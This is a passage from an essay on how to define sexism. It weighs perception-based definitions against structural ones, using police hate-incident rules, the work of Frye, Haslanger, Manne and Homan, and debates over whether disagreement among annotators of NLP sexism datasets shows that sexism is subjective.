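British police have used perception to decide what to record. After racists murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London in 1993, some officers refused to accept that the motive was purely racist. A 1999 public inquiry report therefore defined a racist incident as one "perceived to be racist by the victim or any other person".

Police practice is more modest. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells officers in *Responding to hate* (2020) to record a crime as a hate crime if the victim or anyone else perceives it as one. The person reporting it needs no evidence, and officers shouldn't challenge the perception. But the College adds that accepting it implies no judgement about what anyone did, and prosecutors can't treat the case as a hate crime without evidence of hostility. Perception is a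 reason to investigate. (Sex isn't among the five characteristics that police monitor nationally, although the guidance also applies to hostility based on other characteristics.)

The method caused more trouble with incidents that weren't crimes, since no prosecution would test the perception. Police recorded one such incident against Harry Miller after somebody complained about his tweets on gender recognition. In *Miller v College of Policing* (2021), the Court of Appeal accepted that the recording policy had legitimate aims but found that it interfered too much with free speech, partly because officers had no discretion to reject irrational complaints. The College later required the perception to be reasonable.

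In Policy Exchange's *Non Crime Hate Incidents*, the former police chief Lord Hogan-Howe objects that a subjective test produces inconsistent outcomes. In March 2026, the UK government announced in its *Government response to non-crime hate incidents final report* that it would scrap the category. The College's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026) describes a new system in which trained staff will first assess whether a report has a genuine policing purpose. None of this refutes a perception-based definition of hate, because the police also have to consider free speech and officers' time, but it does illustrate that people who must act on perceptions quickly look for a way to filter them.

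### Whether perception can be the criterion

The Lawrence case suggests a good motive for defining sexism by perception. People with power are often too quick to tell others that what happened to them wasn't prejudice, and a definition that gives the affected person the final word would prevent this.

However, officers who record every report and then look for evidence respect her judgement without treating it as infallible. A woman who calls a remark sexist is also usually making a claim about the remark itself, so "it is sexist because you think so" agrees with her but ignores her reasons. And if respect required people to accept every such judgement, they would have to accept that the Harvard engineers faced no discrimination.

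Defining sexism by perception also helps with measurement, because researchers do not have to agree on a theory of society. Two researchers who disagree about whether women are subordinate can still agree on how many employees judged a remark sexist. But the employees needed some idea of sexism to answer, and the work on intent, harm and feminism suggests that they used different ones. The count would then combine judgments based on different theories.

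Defining "sexist" as "judged sexist" is also circular. A woman who judges a remark sexist would be judging that people judge it sexist, which leaves unexplained what any of them is judging. Defining a word by people's reactions can avoid this problem. For example, we can define a funny joke as one that amuses people, because we can recognize amusement without already knowing what "funny" means. A defender could similarly define a sexist remark as one that makes women feel demeaned as women. This definition is clearer, but it no longer follows what people call sexist, and it excludes compliments that their recipients enjoy.

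A perception-based definition has a harder time accounting for sexism that nobody notices. Before anyone compared Alabama's height rule with the heights of men and women, applicants might have thought it merely strict. Under that definition, the rule would have become sexist when somebody made the comparison, even though it had been excluding the same women all along. The invented company would count as sexist for students who saw the table but not for those who saw one department at a time.

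A defender can reply that sexism depends on how people would judge if they were attentive and well informed. This handles both cases, but the informed judge needs to know how many women the rule excludes, or what each department pays, and those facts seem to explain why the rule or the company is sexist. Her perception is then again evidence of sexism rather than what defines it, though it is very good evidence.

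I think the reply works better for some conduct than for other conduct.

Whether a nickname or a hand on the shoulder is harassment depends partly on whether the recipient welcomes it, but her feelings about her pay don't affect whether it is fair.

Mistaken perceptions create the opposite problem. Suppose a firm marks applications without names, a man scores higher, and the woman who came second sincerely believes that the firm rejected her because of her sex. If her perception is the criterion, the decision was sexist. A defender of this definition can require the perception to be reasonable, as the Supreme Court and later the College of Policing did, but must then explain what makes it reasonable. If it is reasonable only when it fits the evidence about how the firm chose, the criterion becomes that evidence rather than her perception.

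The definition also gives men the same authority over what affects them. A man who loses a place to a woman on a scholarship reserved for women may judge the scholarship sexist, and it does affect him. To discount his perception, a defender of the definition has to explain why it counts for less than hers. The obvious reason is that women as a group have fewer opportunities and less power, but that is a claim about society, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

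## Defining sexism as a social structure

A structural definition locates sexism in how a society divides work, money and authority between the sexes, and in the rules, habits and beliefs that maintain that division. It counts a person or a remark as sexist only if they are connected to the division or to what maintains it. A man who loses a place to a scholarship for women may be as certain of his grievance as a woman kept out of a job by a height rule, so anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently needs an account of the division.

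### From sexist acts to a system

The American philosopher Marilyn Frye adopted a structural definition of sexism because a simpler one had failed. In her essay "Sexism", from *The Politics of Reality* (1983), she recalls pointing out sexism to friends and colleagues who saw nothing objectionable. These disputes were often about whether a person's sex was relevant to a decision, so she first proposed calling something sexist if it marks the difference between the sexes where it is irrelevant.

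But sex is often relevant. Suppose a company needs a supervisor for a crew of men who refuse to take orders from a woman. A woman would probably get less work out of them than an equally able man, so a manager who rejects her for that reason is considering something relevant to the job. Frye didn't think this cleared the decision of sexism. The applicant's sex matters only because of how the men have learned to treat women, which is part of what Frye wanted the word "sexism" to describe.

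Much of the essay therefore describes how people make sex relevant almost everywhere. They greet and address men and women differently, and they dress so that strangers can tell which they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language* notes that English also requires a great deal of what Frye calls "sex-marking". Frye concludes that "sexist" applies first of all to the cultural and economic structures that enforce this sorting and divide people into a dominant and a subordinate group. An act is sexist if it reinforces those structures. The manager's decision qualifies because it leaves the crew's behaviour unchallenged and gives other women a reason not to apply.

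In *Oppression* (1983), an essay from the same book, Frye explains why such structures are hard to see. Someone who inspects one wire of a birdcage can't tell why the bird doesn't fly around it, and inspecting the other wires one at a time wouldn't help. From a few steps back, it is obvious that the wires confine the bird because of how they are connected. The students who saw an unfair company's salaries one department at a time were in much the same position as the person inspecting wires.

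Frye's usual example of a wire is a double bind, a situation with few options, each of which carries a penalty. If a woman is always cheerful, she seems to accept her position, and others don't need to take notice of her. If she isn't, they may find her bitter or difficult to work with, and she can lose a job as a result. Either reaction looks trivial to someone who doesn't notice that the alternative is also penalized.

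She applies the same reasoning to men who hold doors open for women. She writes that men do this even when it makes no practical sense, as when a man loaded with packages opens the door for a woman who is carrying nothing. Yet women get little help with the laundry, or with a report that needs typing at four in the morning. Given this contrast, Frye thinks the gesture implies that women are incapable. She adds that nobody can see this by concentrating on the man's conscious intentions or the woman's perception at the time. If she is right, definitions based on attitudes or perceptions rely on the wrong evidence.

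Frye gives no figures on how often men who open doors refuse more useful help, and a man who holds doors for everybody doesn't fit her description. But her claim is about a pattern, so evidence about what men do could support or undermine it.

The cage also makes oppression sound more complete than it usually is. Frye defines oppression as a system of barriers that immobilise members of one group and subordinate them to another (quoted in Feminism in India's *Book Review*, 2021). But according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, oppressed people don't necessarily find every option blocked, and it is enough that membership of a group exposes them to structures that subordinate them unjustly. On this view, a well-paid woman with plenty of choices could still face sexism at work.

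### Rules, routines and ideology

In *Sexism*, Ann Cudd and Leslie Jones (2008) describe institutional sexism as lying in the explicit rules and implicit norms of institutions. The Catholic Church, for example, explicitly reserves the priesthood for men, and priests outrank nuns in most decisions. Few people now accept an explicit rule that a husband heads the household, but Cudd and Jones argue that ranking priests above nuns still implies it. They also count language and the arts as institutions, although these have few written rules.

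Their other two categories are interpersonal and unconscious sexism. According to an Oxford University Press summary for a textbook that includes the piece, interpersonal sexism, intended or not, occurs in everyday dealings between men and women that no explicit rule governs. Unconscious sexism consists of psychological mechanisms that sustain inequality, often unintentionally. The manager who told an employee that she was a natural mother could illustrate all three categories. His remark is interpersonal, the assumption behind it may be unconscious, and his firm may have a promotion rule that penalises career breaks.

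The philosopher Sally Haslanger asks who, if anyone, is doing the oppressing. In "Oppressions: Racial and Other" (2004), she distinguishes oppression by an agent, in which people misuse their power to harm others, from oppression by a structure. An institution oppresses a group structurally, on her account, when both of these conditions hold:

- Belonging to the group correlates, and not by accident, with a disadvantage that comes from standing in an unjust relation to others.
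- The institution creates, perpetuates or reinforces that relation.

Alabama's height and weight limits for prison guards seem to meet both conditions. They excluded far more women than men, and not by accident, since women are smaller on average. The state never showed that the job required the limits, which is a good reason to call the exclusion unjust, even if the officials acted in good faith. If the job had required them, the same disparity wouldn't have amounted to oppression. Haslanger's "unjust" therefore plays the same role as "wrongful" in Benatar's definition, and people who disagree about justice will apply it differently.

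Kate Manne's *Down Girl* (2017) distinguishes sexism from misogyny. She reserves "sexism" for the ideology that justifies a patriarchal order, meaning the theories and stereotypes that make men's authority look natural or unavoidable. A typical example is the claim that women are by nature more caring and so belong in caring roles. She uses "misogyny" for the enforcement of that order through the hostility women face when they break its norms, for instance by seeking power or refusing to give men sympathy and attention.

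Manne rejects the usual idea that a misogynist hates women in general. A man can adore his wife and his mother and still send vicious messages to a woman who runs for president. He can enforce norms without hating the women who comply with them. This resembles Glick and Fiske's theory that benevolent sexism rewards conventional women while hostile sexism punishes the others, but Glick and Fiske measure people's beliefs. Manne defines misogyny by the hostility women face, so a firm or a court could be misogynistic in her sense even if nobody in it felt any hatred.

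If people absorb a justifying ideology as they grow up, asking them what is sexist may not reveal much. Haslanger argues in later work that it isn't enough, then, to include people with diverse experiences and take what they know at face value. She favours consciousness-raising, in which people compare their experiences and look for a common cause, though she warns that not all apparent consciousness-raising is warranted. The diaries that led students to notice more sexist incidents worked a little like this, and they raise the same worry about whether people are learning to recognise sexism or to imagine it.

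### Gender as a system at several levels

Sociologists have studied how inequality can last when hardly anyone is trying to preserve it. Cecilia Ridgeway and Shelley Correll define gender as a system of social practices that makes people into two significantly different categories and organises inequality around that difference. Barbara Risman describes the system as operating through institutions, interactions, and individuals' identities and beliefs.

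One mechanism connects these levels. Ridgeway and Lynn Smith-Lovin point out that men and women often meet in unequal positions, for example as doctor and nurse. The person in the higher position speaks with more authority and seems more competent. Observers attribute some of this to sex, come to expect more competence from men, and apply that expectation in later hiring decisions, which helps keep the positions unequal. This can happen without anyone disliking women or noticing the process.

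The system also doesn't affect all women alike. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for the way race and sex can combine to produce disadvantages that neither explains alone. One of her examples is a lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it later laid people off by seniority, Black women were especially likely to lose their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964, all of them white, and it wouldn't let the plaintiffs combine their race and sex claims. Measuring sexism with an average for all women can likewise miss disadvantages specific to some of them.

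### Homan's measure of structural sexism

Patricia Homan (2019) quantifies the multilevel theory in *Structural Sexism and Health in the United States*. She defines structural sexism as "systematic gender inequality in power and resources" and measures it separately for US states, married couples and individuals.

The state measure has six indicators. The figures below describe the states where the people in her sample lived between 1998 and 2012.

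| Indicator | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Men's weekly pay divided by women's (full-time workers) | 1.27 | 1.10–1.53 |
| Men's labour force participation divided by women's | 1.21 | 1.03–1.35 |
| Women's poverty rate divided by men's | 1.25 | 0.91–2.07 |
| Men's share of seats in the state legislature | 77.3% | 59.2–95.7% |
| Evangelical Protestants and Mormons as a share of the population | 17.7% | 2.3–71.0% |
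| Women living in a county without an abortion provider | 37.7% | 0–95.7% |

Pay ratios and percentages have different units, so Homan standardised each indicator by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. She then added the six results. A state with average values on all six indicators scores 0. Actual scores ranged from −8.2 to 11.3, with a standard deviation of 3.36.

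The indicators are weakly correlated. Homan reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.64, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2 between any two. Vermont had the highest ratio of women's to men's poverty, yet it was among the five least sexist states overall. Utah had the highest total sexism score, although its poverty ratio was among the five lowest. A single score for each state therefore doesn't show large differences in what women there face.

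Two of the indicators also involve contested judgements. Homan includes the religious groups because they assign women subordinate roles in the church and family, and because earlier research linked their share of a state's population to conservative views on gender, even after accounting for people's own religion. She includes access to abortion because she regards control over reproduction as necessary for equality. Someone who opposes abortion for reasons unrelated to women's status wouldn't accept abortion access as a measure of sexism. However, Homan found that no single indicator was responsible for her results.

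For couples, she divided the husband's earnings, education and age by the wife's, then standardised and added the ratios in the same way. In 45% of couples, the husband earned more than twice as much as the wife.

The individual measure combines answers to four statements about women's roles. In 2004, 9% of the women and 11% of the men agreed with one of them, "a woman's place is in the home, not the office or shop", which nearly matches "Her place is in the home". Although this is an attitude, Homan counts it as structural because people who believe it help to reproduce the inequality, including women who limit their own lives accordingly.

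She linked these scores to a national survey that had followed the same people since 1979. The survey recorded the health of the 3,377 people in the sample at about age 40 and again at about 50. The measures were how many of eight kinds of chronic condition a doctor had diagnosed, self-rated health on a five-point scale, and physical functioning on a 100-point scale.

The next table shows results for married people, from models that include all three sexism measures at once. Each entry is the difference in health associated with a score one standard deviation higher, calculated from Homan's coefficients. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

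| | Chronic conditions | Self-rated health | Physical functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, state score | 14% more* | 0.06 worse* | 0.4 worse |
| Women, couple score | 10% more* | 0.04 worse | 1.2 worse* |
| Men, state score | 12% more* | 0.05 worse | 0.9 worse* |
| Men, couple score | 6% fewer | 0.06 better* | 0.8 better* |

Most of these differences are small. The standard deviation of married women's functioning scores at age 40 was about 8, so 1.2 points is roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. The difference in chronic conditions is larger between extremes. Homan estimates that 45-year-old women in states scoring two standard deviations above average have almost twice as many conditions as those in states scoring two below, which is about the same as the effect of being seven years older. When she included unmarried people, each standard deviation in the state score was associated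 with only about 10% more conditions for women, and the association for men was no longer significant.

People's own beliefs about women's roles barely predicted their physical health, except for a slight increase in chronic conditions among women when the sample included unmarried people. Sexist attitudes could still be harmful, because the questions measured a woman's own beliefs and not those of the people around her.

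Homan interprets the couple results as a conflict in which husbands gain from inequality and wives lose. Illness could also explain them. A wife who falls ill may work less, which raises her husband's share of their earnings, and a husband who falls ill may lower it. This could produce the opposite signs in the table even if unequal marriages harmed nobody. Homan measured earnings and health at about the same time, so her design can't easily separate the two explanations, although illness in middle age wouldn't change a couple's ages and would rarely change their education.

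Men were also less healthy in the states with higher scores. Homan suggests that inequality harms everyone by damaging social relationships and increasing competition, but something else about those states could be making everyone less healthy. She adjusted for poverty, income inequality, racial composition and location in the South, as well as for each person's income, education and health insurance. She couldn't learn much from tracking the same people over time, because only 9% of them moved between the two interviews and states change slowly.

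She also tested whether structural sexism affected women of colour differently from white women and found no significant difference. Intersectional theory gives reason to expect one, but the study divided people only into white and non-white and scored each state for women as a whole, so it could have missed it.

In her 2018 dissertation, Homan applied the same approach to infant mortality and found that it was higher in states with fewer women in the legislature. She estimated that, compared with equal representation, women's underrepresentation was associated with nearly 3,500 excess infant deaths a year, or about one in seven of all US infant deaths at the time. The estimate requires some extrapolation, because men held at least 59% of the seats in every legislature in her 1998–2012 data.

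In *When Religion Hurts* (2021), Homan and Amy Burdette found that women in congregations that barred them from leadership reported worse health than women in more inclusive ones. Only the women in inclusive congregations were healthier than women who didn't attend services. This fits Cudd and Jones's example of the Catholic Church, but part of the difference may arise because healthier women choose different congregations. In her review, *Health consequences of structural sexism* (2024), Homan described a growing number of studies linking structural sexism to health, but still listed better measures, the mechanisms involved and intersectionality among the priorities for research.

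### Objections to structural definitions

Some critics think that only people can be sexist. Quillette's *What is a sexist* (2016) recommends reserving the word for people who treat one sex as superior, or who misuse facts about sex differences to treat individuals as mere members of a group. A height rule has no beliefs and treats nobody as inferior. If "sexist" is an accusation, it seems confused to apply it to a rule, which can't be guilty of anything.

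Structural theorists largely accept the premise. Replying to a similar objection in a debate in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Cheryl O'Donoghue said that institutional sexism isn't intentional because institutions can't have intentions. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, in *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014), attributes oppression partly to the "often unconscious assumptions and reactions of well-meaning people". She argued elsewhere that people who take part in an unjust structure share responsibility for changing it even if they aren't to blame for it. These replies show that the structural use of "sexist" is coherent, but listeners still usually hear the word as an accusation, and a person who has done nothing unusual may reasonably resent it.

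The philosopher Les Burwood, whose article began that debate, raised a different objection. He accepts that an institution is sexist if its rules treat men and women differently without justification. His example is a state pension that begins at 60 for women and 65 for men. But he denies that anyone can infer sexism from unequal numbers alone. Few train drivers are women, for example, and he thinks such gaps exist partly because men and women differ in motivation, temperament and ability.

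O'Donoghue answered that few feminists make this inference. They look for the process that produces the numbers, for instance whether train driving's reputation as men's work discourages women from applying and employers from hiring them. Another respondent, C. McDonald, added that unequal numbers don't prove a difference in ability either. Burwood replied that he relied on separate evidence for such differences.

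The best way to settle a particular case is to change one part of the process and see what happens. James Margaris, a third respondent, cited orchestras that hired more women once the judges couldn't tell the sex of the musicians. That would be hard to explain by ability, since only the judges' information had changed. (The best-known study of such auditions, by Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, has wide margins of error, so the example illustrates the method better than it proves the point.)

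Burwood's objection applies at least partly to Homan's measure. A state's pay ratio doesn't show whether women earn less because of discrimination, childcare or preference. Homan could answer that a norm that leaves childcare to women is part of the structure, as are the preferences people form under it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cause of a pay gap could then count as structural. Haslanger's definition is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires an argument that the relation behind the gap is unjust.

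The remaining objection, that a structural definition rules out sexism against men, applies to some structural definitions but not all. Cudd and Jones define sexism as the oppression of women, so the objection applies to theirs. Benatar, who regards an unjustified male-only draft as sexist, would say that they settle the dispute by definition. But Haslanger's conditions don't mention women. If sexism is a structure that unjustly disadvantages one sex, then which sex it disadvantages is a question of fact, and the answer could differ between societies.

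It could also differ between institutions within one society. A male-only draft is an explicit rule that burdens men, and Burwood's pension made them wait five more years. The political philosopher Hochan Kim treats men's higher suicide rate as a puzzle for theories of structural injustice, since research links it partly to norms of masculinity that discourage men from seeking help. Social structures seem to produce these disadvantages.

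Frye argues that men's burdens belong to an arrangement that benefits them. Her argument depends on the idea that a barrier can mean different things to the people on either side of it. A prison wall keeps outsiders out as well as prisoners in, but it confines only the prisoners. A training module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) similarly says that discrimination against women at work has wider implications because of historical and structural conditions.

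The conscript is still a problem for this argument, because he may die before he receives any of those benefits. A structural definition can count the draft as sexism against him if it is applied to institutions one at a time, rather than only to society as a whole. Otherwise, its defenders need another word for what the draft does to him.

### How one sentence can be sexist

If sexism is a pattern, a labeller who reads a single post sees only one part of it. Frye argues that an act is sexist when it reinforces the structure, so writing a sentence can be sexist. Sentences can reinforce the structure in different ways, and a labeller needs different information to recognise each.

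Some sentences state the ideology that justifies the structure. "Women are happier at home with their children" gives a reason why women should have less money and authority, and a labeller can usually see this from the words alone. The manager's compliment about the natural mother gives the same reason in a warmer tone, so it is sexist under this definition regardless of what he felt or how she took it. "Her place is in the home" also belongs here if it means that she should be at home because she is a woman, rather than because of a personal circumstance such as an injury.

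A post that insults men can also express the ideology. "No man should be trusted with children" implies that childcare is women's work. Under a structural definition, the post can be sexist because it helps keep women at home, whether or not it also wrongs men.

Statements of fact are harder to label. "On average, women are more interested than men in jobs that involve people" may be true, and one person could post it in a discussion of survey data while another used it to argue that a firm needn't interview women for engineering jobs. In Manne's terms, only the second use clearly serves to justify men's position. A labeller who sees the sentence without the discussion has to guess how it was used, and may be tempted to decide by whether the claim is true, which is a separate question.

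Other sentences punish a woman for breaking a norm. For example, someone might write to a candidate, "You left your kids with a nanny for this? Disgusting." The message makes no general claim about women, so a labeller who looks for stereotypes could mark it as not sexist. But it reinforces the structure by making it harder for a mother to seek office. Manne would call it misogyny and keep "sexism" for the ideology behind it, but a detector with only two labels has to classify it as sexist or not sexist.

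To recognise such a punishment, a labeller needs to know whom the writer is addressing and what that woman did. A useful test is whether a father who did the same would receive the same message. A labeller can't apply the test to "You're an idiot" without more information. The message is probably an ordinary insult if the woman has just made an arithmetic mistake, but it may be a punishment for speaking if she has only spoken up in a forum where men say similar things without trouble.

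Other sentences do harm only through repetition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the use of "he" and "man" for people in general, which critics say perpetuates the idea that men are the norm. One instruction that "each user must choose his password" hardly matters, but calling nearly every official, doctor and reader "he" might. Calling that one instruction sexist exaggerates its effect, but it isn't harmless either, because it contributes to the wider pattern.

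Under this definition, even a careful labeller who knows the context about the speaker can find a message hard to label. Imagine a company in which 100 mothers and 100 fathers travel for work. Colleagues ask 90 of the mothers and five of the fathers, "Who's looking after the children?" That difference is good evidence of a norm that makes childcare the mother's job. But the question is the same each time, and most of the people who ask it are probably being friendly. A detector that reads only the words must give all 95 messages the same label.

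## Deciding whether disagreement makes sexism subjective

Missing context explains only some of the disagreement among labellers, who also disagree about texts whose meaning seems plain. Many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software, conclude from this that sexism is subjective, meaning that it depends on each person's view.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that sexism is subjective. Two people can disagree about how far away the moon is, but the distance doesn't depend on what they think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, philosophers generally accept that even deep and widespread moral disagreement wouldn't directly prove that moral truth varies between groups, because some people may have made factual or logical mistakes.

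### Inviting labellers' views or imposing one

The meaning of a split vote depends partly on the instructions the builders gave the labellers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Under descriptive guidelines, labellers are invited to give their own views, as in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they are told to apply one view written down by the builders, whether or not they share it.

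If three of six labellers call a post sexist under descriptive guidelines, the dataset's builders may have learned that opinion is divided. Under prescriptive guidelines, the same vote means somebody misapplied the rules or the rules don't cover the post. Descriptive labelling is a survey, so it needs a representative sample, which can take dozens or hundreds of people per text, and most datasets have only a few. Prescriptive rules always leave gaps, and somebody has to choose whose view they reflect.

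Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is not to choose. The labels then neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

They tested the distinction on hate speech by randomly splitting 60 labellers into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their kappa was 0.20. Another group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, so a definition alone produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions.

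The result shows that people can set their own views aside and follow detailed rules, but not that the rules describe hate speech correctly. Labellers would agree even more on a rule to flag every post that contains an exclamation mark. Builders can therefore impose a definition of sexism for practical reasons while believing that sexism is subjective, or survey opinions while believing that many of them are wrong.

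### The case against subjectivity

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object to the assumption, which they find in Röttger's work among others, that labelling sexism is inherently subjective. If every labeller's view is valid, then so is the view of a labeller who sees nothing wrong with sexism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A text is sexist if it contains a stereotype about a sex, however its readers feel about it.
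2. Stereotypes are collective, so the culture settles whether a text contains one.
3. Offence is individual, and only the reader knows how much a text offends her.
4. Therefore, when labellers disagree about sexism, they differ in how offended they are or in how well they can recognise sexism. The disagreement doesn't show that sexism itself is subjective.

They support the claim that stereotypes are collective by pointing out that researchers can catalogue a culture's gender stereotypes, and that people know these stereotypes without necessarily believing them. They also argue that a stereotype does serious harm because many people share it, while one person acting on a private prejudice does much less.

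As an example of offence, they say an American is more likely than a European to be offended when somebody burns the US flag, although both see the same act. For ability, they cite a study by Larimore and colleagues in which white labellers were worse than Black labellers at identifying racism against Black people. They think no guidelines, however thorough, can replace a lifetime of experience.

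The argument depends on distinguishing what is subjective from what is relative to a culture. Whether coriander tastes good is subjective, since it depends on the person eating it. Whether an old banknote is still valid depends only on what a society does, so a tourist who tries to spend a withdrawn note has made a mistake. Cercas Curry and colleagues think sexism is more like the banknote's validity, in that it depends on the society and individuals can be wrong about it.

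The conclusion leaves out some explanations for the disagreement, including two that the researchers themselves suggest. They suggest that people avoid calling a statement sexist when they agree with it, because they don't want the label themselves, and that others recognise prejudice but ignore it for political reasons. Neither explanation depends on how offended people are or how well they can recognise sexism. Labellers may also disagree because they lack information about who wrote a post and why. None of these explanations makes sexism subjective, so the main conclusion could still hold if they were included.

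### Whether a minority can be right about its own culture

A familiar objection to relativism is that, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, "sexist practices are right according to the values of a sexist culture". A similar problem arises if a culture settles what is sexist. In a town where nearly everybody believes that women belong at home and sees nothing sexist in saying so, "Her place is in the home" would seem not to be sexist, and the one woman who objects would be wrong. Cercas Curry and colleagues want the opposite, writing that it matters when a minority with relevant experience disagrees with a majority without it.

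Their best answer is to separate which stereotypes a culture contains from which remarks its members call sexist. The stereotype is unusually common in the town, so the woman is right that the sentence expresses it, even if all her neighbours deny this. Members of a culture can be wrong about it, just as native speakers often deny following a grammatical rule that a linguist can hear them follow.

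That answer has two problems. First, it doesn't cover prejudices that nobody else shares. If a man decides on his own that women are too impulsive to keep bees, his belief looks sexist even though it doesn't repeat a stereotype his culture holds about beekeeping. One could say that he is applying an older stereotype about impulsiveness, but someone else's prejudice might not draw on any existing stereotype. Second, the neighbours may agree that their belief is widespread and insist that it is also true. They would then be disputing whether it counts as a "stereotype", and a catalogue of the town's beliefs can't settle that.

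The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another way for a dissenter to be right. Moral truth relative to a society's code might depend on what the code's fundamental standards imply, and members of the society can be wrong about that. If the town also believes that people should choose their own work, the woman can argue that her neighbours are violating their own principle. This wouldn't help her in a town with no such principle. She also belongs to several groups, including the town, her country, women, and perhaps a religion. Their standards may conflict, and it is unclear which apply to her.

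*But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!* (Haslanger 2007) describes a family disagreement of this kind. A girl of about 12 tells her parents that crop-tops are cute, and they deny it. Haslanger suggests that the girl's claim is true relative to her school, where the pupils' shared habits determine what counts as cute, and false relative to her parents' social world. Neither claim is merely a matter of personal taste. But the parents want to say that something is wrong with the school's standard, and so far they have only said that theirs is different.

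She considers two ways to give them more. Some social worlds might have better ways of forming beliefs, for example because they allow open criticism. But it is hard to find a neutral test of "better". If all the pupils agree with a girl called Hannah about what is cute, asking Hannah is a perfectly reliable way to find out, but that hardly makes the practice a good one. Alternatively, the parents can look for common ground that their daughter also accepts and argue from there, in which case she owes them a reply. Haslanger leaves open what makes common ground legitimate. Stahl (2014), in *Criticizing Social Reality from Within*, adds that we should expect difficulty because sexism pervades the categories in which people understand themselves.

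Cultural relativity doesn't justify taking a majority vote among labellers. Even if a culture determines what is sexist, a vote is only evidence about the culture, and the votes of three or six labellers may be poor evidence.

### Whether a stereotype is enough

Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest asking labellers whether a text "makes reference to stereotypes" about a group. If labellers took this question literally, they would flag many complaints about sexism.

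In *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"*, Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) labelled 11,834 French tweets. The title quotes a remark to a researcher about attending a conference. They found sexist content in 4,047 tweets, but about 80% of those reported or denounced somebody else's sexism, and only about 825 were sexist themselves. The share of reports is high partly because the team searched for hashtags that women used to share their experiences. Still, a moderator who removed everything with sexist content from this collection would delete about four complaints for every sexist tweet.

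Those tweets included reports of groping as well as stereotypes, but the same problem arises with stereotypes alone. Chiril, Benamara and Moriceau (2021), in *Be nice to your wife! The restaurants are closed*, give the example of a tweet that quotes the stereotype "football is not for girls" and rejects it by adding that this is over now. The video-labelling scheme in *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) classifies both criticism and reports of sexism as non-sexist. EXIST labels them YES, so EXIST's builders could accept the literal question more easily.

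A message doesn't have to express a stereotype to count as sexist either. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) describes labelling rules under which phrasing alone can make a message sexist, for example when it humiliates someone with a sexist insult but makes no claim about women.

One obvious fix is to ask whether the author endorses a stereotype. That works for the football tweet, but it requires labellers to judge what the author meant. *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) reproduces one of EXIST's examples, a teacher's tweet that a pupil "could not believe he'd lost a race against a girl". EXIST treats the tweet as a report of sexism, but the teacher might equally have found the boy's surprise funny and harmless. There is presumably a fact about what she meant, so two labellers who disagree about it can't both be right. But they can disagree without one being more easily offended or worse at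 recognising sexism than the other.

Trained labellers can agree well about such questions. Chiril's five labellers reached a kappa of 0.72 on whether a tweet had sexist content, and two labellers in the later study reached 0.79 on stereotypes. This is some evidence that the content of a text doesn't depend only on who reads it. But all the labellers were master's students whose degrees covered communication and gender, and they had all trained for the task, so their shared education may explain much of the agreement.

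### The perspectivist reply

Perspectivists, who keep each labeller's answers, can reply that Cercas Curry and colleagues have no independent way to tell who is good at recognising sexism. Experience might help, but the three authors concede that belonging to the targeted group isn't always enough, and that it may be impossible to know which characteristics a labeller needs. If the only test of ability is whether a labeller finds the sexism that the researchers find, "less able" means "disagrees with the researchers". Merging the answers would also hide the minority that the three authors want to protect, and *Perspectives in Play* (2025) gives this as a reason for keeping every label.

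Some perspectivists apply the same reasoning to stereotypes themselves. *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*, by Comandini, Speranza and colleagues (2026), describes a competition to detect gender stereotypes in Italian. Its labellers judged whether a text "reflects or refers to a gender stereotype", which is almost the question that Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend. According to EVALITA, the campaign that hosted the competition, four experts labelled each of about 1,000 texts. The organisers expected some disagreement even among experts and recorded the share of yes answers for each text. They treat shares between 0 and 1 as degrees of stereotyping, whereas such shares would come from errors if culture settled the question clearly.

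This reply is strong advice about keeping records but a weaker argument that sexism is subjective. A hospital can record three doctors' conflicting diagnoses without holding that the patient has three diseases. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid answers, and notes that labellers also disagree because they misread guidelines or lose concentration. A split vote looks the same whether it comes from several valid answers or from these mistakes. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) says only that several valid perspectives "may exist" in subjective tasks, which leaves open whether they exist for a given text.

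Perspectivists who do think that every answer is valid also can't fully support the lone objector in the sexist town. They would preserve her answer, but they would have to reject her claim that her neighbours are mistaken.

### Seventy-six students and 210 jokes

Whether disagreement follows social divisions or personal quirks is partly an empirical question. In *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues asked 76 first-year psychology students to label 210 jokes from Spanish-language Twitter as sexist or not. The researchers had chosen only jokes they considered prejudiced against women. In one joke, a female Socrates knows only that she doesn't know what to wear. The students called the jokes sexist 81% of the time.

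Afterwards the students answered six questions measuring what the researchers call hostile neosexism, roughly hostility to feminism. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.78 among the 12 least hostile students and 0.60 among the 12 most hostile. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance, but it doesn't fall sharply when nearly all the answers are the same.

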